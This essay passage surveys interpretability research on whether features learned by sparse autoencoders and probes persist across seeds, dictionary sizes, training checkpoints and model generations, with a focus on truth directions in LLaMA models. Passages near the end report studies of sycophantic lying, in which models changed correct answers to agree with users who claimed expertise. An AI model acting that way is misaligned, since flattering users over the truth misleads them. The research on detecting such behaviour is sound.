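Features can seem to be abandoned between two dictionaries even when both were trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting parameters. With dictionaries of 131,000 entries for one part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between seeds. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of active features depended more on the seed than those trained with a penalty on activation strength. Minder and colleagues' remedy belongs to the first family, so it may also be more sensitive to the seed, although it uses crosscoders, which may behave differently.

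*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale with GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. The researchers trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries each, with different seeds, and measured how often each feature had a close match in another dictionary. The average was about 75 per cent, but few features were near it. Many reappeared in almost every dictionary, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

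The unstable features had much less effect on the model's predictions. They responded mostly to fragments of words, capitals and punctuation, and they were active less than half as often as the stable ones. To compensate, the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one, but the predictions still suffered far less. Taken together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every dictionary, so they weren't just noise. Some of what looks like turnover is only a different way of dividing the same region into features.

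A study that trains a separate dictionary at each checkpoint, as Stecher and colleagues' did, needs a baseline for how much two dictionaries of the same model differ. Suppose that two dictionaries of one model share 75 per cent of their features, and that dictionaries of an old and a new model share 60 per cent. The change of model doesn't account for all of the 40 per cent that fail to match, because 25 per cent would fail to match even if the model stayed the same. If retraining the dictionary and changing the model cause mismatches independently, the share of features that survived is 0.60 / 0.75, or 80 per cent.

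Researchers also tend to use bigger dictionaries for bigger models, and this can produce entries that look like new features even when the model represents nothing new. If a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, a small dictionary might cover the circle with four entries and a large one with forty, each responding to a narrower range of times. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, simulated an extreme case in which one very common feature of this kind took up so many entries that a dictionary with 100 million entries captured only 3 million features. They don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. Their dictionaries did not do so on artificial data where points also varied in their distance from the centre.

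### The atomic theory

A larger dictionary can also make an old feature seem to vanish, even though the model has not changed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) explains how this happens. Suppose a model has separate directions for pets, dogs and cats, and every text about a dog or a cat is also about a pet. A dictionary with room for one entry will learn something close to "pet". With room for two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no entry responds to pets in general, which is called feature splitting. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, and the "pet" feature returns.

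They found the same pattern in words beginning with "a". In a dictionary of 512 entries, a single entry responded to at least 88 per cent of the words in each group examined ("ab", "ah", "ap" and "as"). In a dictionary of 2,048, the nearest equivalent still responded to every "ah" word but to only 24 per cent of the "ab" words, because "ab" now had its own entry. Researchers call it absorption when a general feature stops responding to inputs that a more specific feature now covers. In a dictionary of 131,072 entries, the general feature was back and responded to at least 93 per cent of the words in every group.

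Peng and colleagues explain this with what they call the atomic theory. It assumes that a model builds every activation vector by adding a few directions from a fixed stock of atomic features, using at most K of them for any one text. They prove that if texts combine these atoms in enough different ways, describing the activations exactly with any smaller stock takes at least 2K directions for some text.

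Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom and describe the activations only approximately. For these, Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle", which says that a dictionary of m entries, with the right sparsity, will contain every atom that satisfies

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where p_i is how often atom i is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to be among the m commonest, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms qualify, but those that already qualified still do. Many features of a small dictionary should therefore reappear in every larger one.

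They tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually for use in search, and doesn't write anything. They used about 90 million texts to train dictionaries of nine sizes, doubling from 512 entries to 131,072. Two features matched if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, which means they could be up to about 45 degrees apart. This is much closer than two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

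The percentages below are shares of the smaller dictionary's features. For the control in the last column, Peng and colleagues retrained the Gemini dictionary at the same size with a new seed.

| Dictionary size | Matched in every larger dictionary, Gemini | Matched in every larger dictionary, Nemotron | Matched at the same size with a new seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
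| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

Their main result, that about 70 per cent of features persist, comes from the middle row. The other two rows show less persistence, apparently for different reasons. At 32,768 entries, retraining alone loses nearly half the features, so most of the apparent turnover may be due to the seed. At 512, retraining loses very few, but many entries don't persist after an increase in size. Peng and colleagues think small dictionaries mix several atoms into one entry. For example, one entry in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to both mathematical transforms and the Transformers robots, which had separate entries in the largest dictionary.

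The result also depends on how many features a dictionary may use for each text. Peng and colleagues had allowed 32 for the smaller dictionaries and 128 for the largest. When they raised the limit to 128 for the 4,096-entry dictionaries, persistence fell to 58.7 per cent for Gemini and 63.6 per cent for Nemotron. With a limit of 128 for every dictionary, the "a" feature also no longer disappeared and returned, so the splitting may have come mainly from the limit being too low.

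Two other predictions held up reasonably well. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure never exceeded 15 per cent. Peng and colleagues also looked for general and specific categories together, such as continents and countries or families and genera of organisms, and the two largest dictionaries recovered them best.

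This is good evidence that features found by one dictionary often reappear in another, but weaker evidence for atoms. The theorem doesn't predict the 70 per cent figure or any other. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms the theorem guarantees a dictionary will recover grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, and would be a tiny fraction of a large dictionary. Peng and colleagues call this guarantee "fairly weak" and note that dictionaries recover far more atoms in simulations. Common features were also the most likely to persist, as the theory predicts, but one would probably expect that without a theory of atoms.

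All these results come from varying the dictionary while keeping the model fixed, so they can't show whether a larger model keeps a smaller one's features. In the study's one comparison between models, the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries had about 11,000 features (roughly 8 per cent of each dictionary) that responded to the same texts, with a correlation of at least 0.7. But the two models come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Peng and colleagues suggest that models may learn more of a common stock of atoms as they get larger. If they are right, the pessimist is wrong about turnover, but testing the idea would require dictionaries of a fixed size, trained on models of several sizes.

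## Features lost and replaced while a model trains

The simplest place to look for abandoned features is a single training run. Its checkpoints share an architecture and a source of training text, so neither can explain a difference between them. Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models with 154 published checkpoints each. Each model trains for 143,000 steps, and each step updates the parameters using about two million tokens of text.

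### The first thousand steps

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints at once from Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each feature has 32 vectors, one per checkpoint, and the length of each vector shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. Most features had one of two histories.

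Some features existed at step 0, when the parameters were still random. A random network turns different words into different lists of numbers, so it can have a direction for a particular word before it has learned anything. These features suddenly weakened around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded.

The others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. For example, if a text has already included "Mrs Dalloway", these features can help the model predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". More complex features tended to appear later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

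Ge and colleagues also report that most features of this second kind lasted. They counted the checkpoints at which each feature's direction was longer than 0.3, and for most features the count was more than 60 per cent of the 32. This result is stronger than it seems, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 and survived to the end would be present at only 21 checkpoints, or 66 per cent. But a low count doesn't show that a feature was lost, because one that appeared after step 10,000 could be present at no more than 12 checkpoints even if it never went away.

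Directions changed much more than features did. For most features, the directions before and after step 1,000 were almost at right angles, and from then on they turned slowly. The crosscoder still matched the features across the change because they responded to the same text. Someone who compared only directions would wrongly conclude that the model had replaced nearly all its features.

The model therefore never learned most of the features that faded. A random network's direction for a particular word doesn't produce any success that a realist would need to explain.

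### Word frequencies

Models do have a crude kind of success early in training. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, found that a model's predictions first come to resemble the overall frequencies of single words, whatever the context. Still early in training, they move away from these and towards the frequencies of word pairs, and later of longer sequences. A model in the first stage might continue "the cat drank the" with another "the", because "the" is common.

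Each rough theory of English helped the model predict before giving way to the next, which seems to support the pessimist, but the information behind a theory can remain in the model. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, repeated the test on two Pythia models and also trained probes on their activations. The predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 in the 410-million-parameter model and at step 128 in the one-billion-parameter model, and then moved away from them. At the end of training, a probe on the best layer could still account for almost 89 per cent of the variation in log token frequency, on tokens held out from the probe's training.

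An identity that Wang and colleagues use suggests why a model might keep it:

log p(York | New) = log p(York) + PMI(York; New)

The first term on the right depends only on how common "York" is. The second, the pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how many times more likely "York" is after "New" than overall. Suppose "York" is one token in 10,000 overall but one in ten after "New". With natural logarithms, the first term is −9.2, the second is 6.9, and the sum is −2.3, the logarithm of one tenth. Including the word before "New" in the context would add a third term and leave the first two unchanged.

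So the old theory can survive as a term in the new one, much as Newton's laws survive as a limiting case of Einstein's. The identity shows that a model need not discard word frequency when it stops predicting from word frequency alone, though it doesn't show that the model computes the probabilities in this order.

### Pressure that fades and returns

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know when training works on a concept. A probe can't show this, because it only detects whether the information is present. They used the gradient of the penalty, which measures how much a small change to the activations in any given direction would change the penalty. If a large part of the gradient lies along the directions that encode a concept, the penalty is sensitive to that concept.

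Suppose a probe finds k directions for a concept in a model with d activations per token. Wang and colleagues compute π, the fraction of the gradient's total squared length that lies along those directions. Random directions would capture k/d on average, so they define

engagement = log₂(π ÷ (k/d))

In the smaller model d is 1,024, and the probe for parts of speech has 15 directions, which would capture about 1.5 per cent of the gradient by chance. If they captured 3 per cent, the engagement would be 1. The researchers then subtract the engagement of a control probe, trained to learn a random label for each word, and call the result Concept Energy. For parts of speech it was typically about 0.38 from step 64 onwards, which means the real probe's directions captured about 1.3 times as much of the gradient, relative to chance, as the control's did.

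They measured this at 19 checkpoints for 12 concepts, including word frequency, parts of speech, grammatical relations and the names of people and places. Probe scores usually rose through training and then levelled off. Concept Energy often behaved differently, and could peak, fall and rise again after the probe's score had settled. It had more than one peak in about 45 per cent of the combinations of concept and layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may have to keep reinforcing a concept, or may learn it at several points.

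Some of those peaks may be noise. Parts of speech had exactly one peak in every layer of both models, while the statistics of word pairs and triples often had several. The probes for those statistics use a single direction, and the researchers calculate that this makes the probes' random variation nearly four times that of a probe with 15 directions.

A fall in Concept Energy is also poor evidence that a model has abandoned a concept. Concept Energy is based on a share of the gradient, so it can fall simply because the penalty has become more sensitive to something else. Wang and colleagues warn that it doesn't measure whether the model relies on the concept. It can also fall and recover during training while a probe detects no loss, so a history of features that compares only two checkpoints could easily mistake a temporary fall for a lasting one.

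### Features for making verbs agree

Bayazit and colleagues measured the effects of features on subject–verb agreement in Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three open models with about a billion parameters each. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer, usually using three checkpoints at a time.

The three Pythia checkpoints had been trained on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (about steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000). At 128 million tokens, the model's accuracy was close to chance. By 4 billion it chose the right verb more than 90 per cent of the time, and its accuracy then held steady. So if a feature mattered at 4 billion tokens but not at the end, the model stopped using it after learning the task.

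At each checkpoint, the researchers picked out the ten features with the largest effects on agreement. They described each one by reading the passages that activated it most, without seeing when it had mattered. The three lists overlap and contain 24 features between them. These are some of them, with the share of each feature's total effect that falls at each checkpoint:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
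|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Nouns made of several words | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues classify seven of the 24 features as specific to the middle checkpoint and nine as specific to the last. Four matter mainly at the first two checkpoints, three at the first and last, and one at the last two. None is specific to the first checkpoint or matters about equally at all three.

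That is a lot of turnover for a skill that had stopped improving, but the classes are rough. One of the seven "middle" features, which responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students", has shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, so it still had some effect at the end. Only four of the seven have a final share below 0.05. They respond to full stops, nouns made of several words, regular plurals, and something the researchers couldn't identify. Bayazit and colleagues also found less turnover when they plotted up to a hundred features for each task. The important features were mainly shared between the last two checkpoints, although many still belonged to only one.

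The "man" feature shows that a loss between two checkpoints may not be permanent. "Man" has an irregular plural, so a model can't tell "man" from "men" by looking for a final "s", and a special detector is useful. At 4 billion tokens the detector had almost no effect on agreement, but by the end its effect, relative to its total, was nearly as large as at the start. The feature for "woman" changed in the same way, but less sharply. Perhaps other features temporarily served the same function, so that deleting this one made little difference. A researcher who had stopped at 4 billion tokens would have counted "man" as abandoned. Similarly, most colleagues of the eighteenth-century atomists Laudan discusses rejected their view, but scientists later returned to atoms.

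The shares seem fairly reliable. Bayazit and colleagues checked them by deleting important features one at a time in crosscoders trained on pairs of Pythia checkpoints. The rank correlation between the estimated shares and the measured effects averaged 0.945, compared with 0.787 for relative decoder norms.

 

The list of features is less reliable because the crosscoder used the ordinary sparsity penalty, which has the flaws that Minder and colleagues found. Those flaws probably affected the plural-noun features. One feature, for regular plurals, matters only at 4 billion tokens, and another, for plural nouns in technical writing, matters only at the end. These could be two features, or one that the crosscoder divided between two entries. OLMo's list has the same pattern, with one regular-plural feature that matters only at 4 billion tokens and another only at 33 billion.

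The crosscoder also describes the finished model worst. When the researchers replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the average penalty rose by 0.03 at the first checkpoint, 0.16 at the second and 0.54 at the last. The reconstruction could be leaving out a feature that the final model still uses.

Bayazit and colleagues think that models move from detectors for particular words and endings to more abstract grammatical ones. Much of the Pythia list fits this, but Pythia and OLMo sometimes differ in which features come late. A feature for nouns made from verbs, such as "performance", matters mostly at the end of Pythia's training, while in OLMo a feature for such nouns matters only at the earliest of the three checkpoints. If one model loses a feature that another gains, the loss is weak evidence that something was wrong with the feature.

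In BLOOM, features for single languages seemed to merge into shared ones. After 6 billion tokens of training, the model had a feature that detected main verbs only in English. Later checkpoints had more features that worked across several languages, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet. If the features did merge, that would be restructuring, but the old and new features don't conflict.

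### Immature and mature features

The pessimist's first premise is that the lost features had succeeded. Older research on arithmetic shows why the kind of success matters. Researchers trained small networks on sums that wrap round, as on a clock, where four hours after ten is two. A network first memorises the answers to its training sums and only much later becomes able to do new ones, a pattern the researchers call grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues analysed such a network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) and found that it built a general method, which treats numbers as rotations around a circle, before its scores on new sums improved. Training then removed the memorised answers. Later work has found similar progress before scores improve in other small tasks.

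The network lost its memorised answers even though they were correct for every training sum. But that success doesn't need a no-miracles argument, because a list of correct answers trivially gives correct answers. Success on new cases does call for an explanation, and the memorised list didn't work on new cases.

We can call a feature mature at a checkpoint if deleting it there makes the model noticeably worse on text outside its training set. An immature feature is present, but the model doesn't yet depend on it in this way. The definition mustn't require the feature to survive later training, or the realist's claim that models keep their mature features would be true by definition.

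A probe can detect a feature before it has fully developed. In the smaller of Wang and colleagues' models, a probe's accuracy in predicting whether the coming verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, while the model's own choice of verbs improved fastest around step 1,400. The probe's early success may have owed little to grammar, because a classifier given only the last word before the verb scored about 85 per cent, and the probe passed that level only after roughly 1,000 steps.

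Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, test for usefulness more directly. At each checkpoint they break the activations into parts, keep a selection, and check whether this preserves the model's predictions. In seven models, preserving the predictions took a much smaller selection than reconstructing the activations did. A dictionary can therefore include many features that make little difference to the model's predictions, and turnover among those features does not support the pessimist's argument.

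Most of the losses described so far fail the test of maturity or aren't really losses. The features of the random network were not successes the model had learned. Word frequency was useful early on, but the model kept that information. The best candidates for the loss of a mature feature are the four Pythia features that had large effects at 4 billion tokens and almost none at the end of training. At 4 billion tokens the model was already good at agreement, and the test sentences were not simply passages for it to memorise.

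A realist could still call these features scaffolding, since 4 billion tokens is only 1.4 per cent of Pythia's training. The model was good at agreement, but a feature might have been useful only because better ones hadn't formed yet. Its success was still real, just as caloric was useful before physicists had anything better. But this possibility limits what we can infer from the case about models that have finished training.

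BLOOM allows a test later in training, because its middle checkpoint, at 55 billion tokens, comes about 16 per cent of the way through. Bayazit and colleagues made four lists of its important features, using different sets of languages. Only four features on those lists have their whole effect at that checkpoint. The researchers couldn't interpret three of them, and the fourth responds to rows of repeated dots, which they attribute to an oddity in the training data.

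The first premise is therefore true of some features, but the clearest examples are narrow, and one of them, the detector for regular plurals, may have persisted under a different entry in the lists. None is a broad concept that a well-trained model used and then lost. Such a loss would be hard to find in these lists, because they cover only the features that matter most for choosing between verbs like "has" and "have".

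## What changes between smaller and larger models, and between generations

Truth is much broader than the features that Pythia lost, and it has become the standard example of a concept that models represent differently as they grow. It is also fairly easy to study, because researchers can use statements that nobody disputes, such as "The city of Paris is in France."

### Numbers in three sizes of LLaMA-2

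In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied LLaMA-2, Meta's family of open models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote thousands of simple statements from fixed templates, ran them through the models and recorded the activations at each statement's full stop.

The reason for looking at the end of the statement came from an earlier experiment. It gave a model a prompt asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, then copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token and one layer at a time. Copying from the city's name made the answer "TRUE" more likely, as expected. Copying from the end of the statement did too, even though the words there were the same in both prompts. The model had presumably stored something there about the statement as a whole.

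Some of the statements compared numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, as in "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", and others used "smaller" instead. Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. The picture was different in each model:

- In the 7B model, statements clustered by their wording, for instance by whether they contained "eighty".
- In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but the "larger" statements did so in one direction and the "smaller" statements in the opposite direction.
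- In the 70B model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

A feature for "the first number is larger" could explain the 13B result. The first number is larger in both "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", which is true, and "Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four", which is false. The feature would therefore separate true from false in both sets, but with the signs reversed. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models mostly represent surface characteristics, that large ones also represent abstract properties such as truth, and that models in between have features at an intermediate level.

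The plots show only the two directions of greatest variation in each model, so we can see which features become prominent with size but not which ones disappear. The 7B model could have a truth direction that accounts for less variation than differences in wording do. The 70B model must still distinguish "eighty" from "seventy", or it couldn't predict text about numbers. A pessimist therefore couldn't conclude from the plots that each model had replaced the smaller one's feature with something better.

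Interventions are more informative. Marks and Tegmark computed a truth direction by subtracting the average activations of false statements from those of true ones. They then added or subtracted this direction while a model judged statements on an unrelated subject, the meanings of Spanish words. In the table, 0 means that the intervention had no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as true with as much confidence as it had in real truths, or the reverse.

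| Statements that supplied the direction | Model | False treated as true | True treated as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements about cities | 13B | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Plain and negated statements about cities | 70B | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" statements about numbers | 13B | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" statements about numbers | 70B | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The direction from the number statements had much more effect in the larger model, which fits the plots, but the direction from the city statements worked about equally well in both. So the 13B model already seems to have had a fairly general truth direction, and the larger model may differ mainly in how well number statements line up with it. I would not put too much weight on the exact figures, because a direction taken from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the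 13B model.

### Why "not" is a good test

A model trained to predict text could represent how likely a statement is as text instead of whether it is true. For the plain city statements, Marks and Tegmark report a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability that the 70B model gives it. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is in" is France, which is also the true answer.

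After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still ranks France first among countries, presumably because texts that mention Paris so often mention France. Now the likely answer is false, and the correlation falls to −0.63. With Spanish words it goes from 0.95 to −0.89. A direction that responded only to familiar pairings would look like an excellent truth detector on the plain statements and would get most of the negated ones backwards. (These correlations all use the largest model's probabilities, so they explain why negation is a useful test, and say nothing about whether smaller models are worse at it.)

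Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text ending in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish words but worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tend to be false, so the truth probes had picked up something besides likelihood. They could still have picked up whether a statement is commonly believed, because every statement in the study was uncontroversial. Such a proxy may track a real property other than truth.

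Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran the negation test on more models. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and inventors, and tested them on the negated versions. They measured each probe by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and they counted anything higher as a success.

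| Models | Topics on which the probes passed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

That trend is clear, but the pass mark is so low that a probe scoring 0.51 would pass. A probe that separated true from false perfectly but with the signs reversed would fail, even though the model plainly represented the difference.

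The choice of layer matters here too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probe for plain city statements was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to zero, so they got nearly every pair backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions that separate true from false for plain and negated statements are opposite in the early layers, then at right angles, and finally the same.

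The change that appears between a small model and a large one also appears between the early and late layers of a single model. This weakens the pessimist's case, because it suggests that a larger model can still compute the proxy in its early layers and then compute something closer to truth in later ones. The difference between layers also complicates Bao and colleagues' comparison, since they tested each model at one layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In Llama 2 7B, only one of the six topics had a clear peak at any layer. The small model's failure probably reflects a weaker truth direction, but a different layer might have given a different score.

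Wording can also explain apparent gains from size in tasks that don't involve negation. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined probes that read the location of a place from its name in LLaMA-2. For places in New York City, the probes explained 22 per cent of the variation in location in the 7B model and 36 per cent in the 70B model. The larger model may just be better at exploiting clues such as the name of a borough, rather than having formed a map of the city, since a classifier that saw only the spelling of the names, and used no language model, explained 33 per cent. For places around the world, the probes explained about 90 per cent in both models and spelling explained only 61 per cent, so the models do add something there, and the smaller one already adds most of it.

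### One truth direction or several

Evidence since 2023 supports a more modest claim than the original one. Models with several billion parameters have directions that separate true from false statements on many subjects, but they also have directions that work on only one subject. Which kind a researcher finds depends on the statements, the layer and the prompt.

Poulis and colleagues found the limits by making the statements harder. A probe trained on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored 0.57 when the list had five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. They also found that putting "Is the following correct?" in front of simple factual claims produced a direction almost at right angles to the original one. If one added question can change the direction this much within a single model, a difference in direction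 between two models is weak evidence that either has changed its concept of truth.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Correctness Is a Direction* that correctness isn't a single concept for the models they tested. They compared directions for correct answers to science questions, biology questions, and questions that invite popular misconceptions. In two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the three directions were nearly at right angles to one another. In a third model, with 2 billion parameters, they partly aligned. The models come from three different developers, so the difference may have little to do with size.

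Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides are right. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and used five kinds of statement: those true by definition, in fact, by logic, or within a story, and ethical statements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but these probes failed almost completely on sycophantic lying, where the model had changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all of these together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on all of them.

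Poor transfer doesn't show that a model lacks a general truth direction. Suppose a model has one direction for truth in general and another for truth about cities. Both separate true city statements from false ones, so a probe trained only on cities will probably learn a mixture of the two. To isolate directions specific to one subject, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the subjects, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They then trained probes for single subjects on what was left. These probes still worked well on their own subject but were close to chance on the others.

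They also give a reason to doubt that two probes at right angles measure different things. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, but on these statements the activations effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions. Two directions can differ greatly in the thousands of dimensions where the activations barely vary and still rank the statements in nearly the same order. The ordinary cosine between two probes accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how well one worked on the other's task, and a version weighted by the spread of the activations accounted for 98 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues have evidence besides angles, however, since their science direction also failed when applied to the questions about misconceptions.

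A probe might detect a general truth direction that has little effect on a model's answers. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along various truth directions while it answered factual questions. The narrow directions slightly increased its preference for the right answer on average, while the general one slightly reduced it. Detecting a general truth direction with a probe may therefore not be enough to show that a concept persists across models.

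*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives a reason for a text predictor to represent truth. In its simplest setting, a one-layer network reads two statements in a row, and either both are correct or both are random. If the first is correct, the network should predict the second from the facts it has memorized, and if not, it should spread probability across the possible answers. The network learns the facts first and the rest of the mechanism in later phases. Real text is much messier, but a page with one false claim probably contains more of them, so a truth direction could improve predictions.

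Separately trained models seem to represent truth in fairly similar ways. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from Meta, Alibaba and Google. For each pair, they used only neutral text to fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, then used the map to transfer a truth or sentiment probe. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the advantage over chance of probes trained directly on the receiving model. If a directly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.97, the transferred one would score between about 0.88 and 0.93. The maps were fitted without truth labels, so they could not have created this similarity.

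Directions that push a model towards true answers or positive words transferred less reliably than probes. They kept between 44 and 93 per cent of their effect in another model, and in eleven of the twelve cases they kept a smaller share than the probe did. Part of that loss may come from imperfect maps between the models, and nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance.

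### Models that moved away from a human standard

In two well-known cases, models matched people or animals less closely as they improved. Both cases look like evidence of turnover, since models that stop resembling them have presumably changed in some way.

For about a decade, vision networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting how neurons respond in the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the monkey brain that deals with objects. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues reported in *Performance-Optimized Deep Neural Networks Are Evolving into Worse Models of Inferotemporal Visual Cortex* (2023) that this trend had reversed and the most accurate networks were now worse predictors. They also mapped which parts of an image drove the neurons, and found that the networks increasingly relied on different parts. Gokce and Schrimpf trained several hundred networks under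 controlled conditions for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, and found that the match with neurons levels off with scale, while the match with human behaviour keeps improving.

The other case concerns reading times. People slow down at words they don't expect, and a language model can be used to measure how unexpected a word is. This measure, called surprisal, is the same negative log probability that training uses as a penalty. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (2023), Oh and Schuler examined why larger models predict text better but reading times worse. Much of the error came from names. A large model may have been trained on thousands of documents that mention an obscure politician, and so give the surname a high probability after the first name, while most readers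 still slow down at it.

Neither result directly shows that a feature has disappeared. Surprisal depends on the whole network's output, so the large model could have every feature of the small one and just predict more names correctly. Kuribayashi and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) that predictions taken from the inner layers of large models fit human reading about as well as those of small models, or better. The large models apparently still computed the more human estimate, and their later layers improved on it.

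The evidence from vision is somewhat stronger, because it concerns what the networks respond to as well as what they output. But the match between a network and a neuron is measured with a regression that weights the network's activations to reproduce the neuron's firing. The match can get worse because the network has lost a feature, or because other features have become more prominent and made that feature harder for the regression to find. Linsley and colleagues repaired the match by training networks to attend to the parts of an image that people find important, so accuracy doesn't by itself make a network less like the brain. A model can also depart from a human standard and be right, as it is when it predicts the politician's surname.

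### From one release to the next

Direct comparisons of successive releases are rare. For truth, Bao and colleagues come about as close as anyone, because they tested both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Llama 3.1 8B did as well on their test as Llama 2 13B, and much better than Llama 2 7B, which is almost the same size. So the newer generation improved the truth direction about as much as nearly doubling the parameters did within Llama 2.

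The cause of the improvement is much harder to identify. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, so the newer model's training data included far more text about cities and inventors. Changes in data can also remove features. If a developer filtered out old web forums, a feature that detects forum signatures would be of little use in the next model.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also changed, and its vocabulary grew from 32,000 tokens to about 128,000. A model that receives a city's name as three tokens needs features to combine them. If the new tokenizer keeps the name whole, the newer model doesn't need those features, and a count would show several features lost only because the text was split differently.

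A difference in architecture can make a feature seem to vanish when it has only moved to other components. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) compares attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, by how well each one registers whether a statement is true to its context. These scores carried over well between related models. Between Vicuna 7B, a descendant of LLaMA, and the unrelated Mistral 7B, the correlation was only 0.10, and rotating one model's activations to match the other's raised it to 0.31. Sadeghi and Becker's probes did far better between unrelated models, probably because they read a whole layer, regardless of which component had supplied the information.

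Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, is the one factor researchers can isolate, because developers often release versions of a model from before and after it. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The representation of ordinary truth seems to survive further training well. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that a truth direction fitted once on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, still scored between 0.94 and 1.00 in fifteen models, most of them fine-tuned versions of the original. Together, these results are a fairly clear example of restructuring, since the truth feature remains but its relation to sycophancy changes. Someone who compared an old base model with a new chatbot could easily mistake this effect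 of post-training for a difference between generations.

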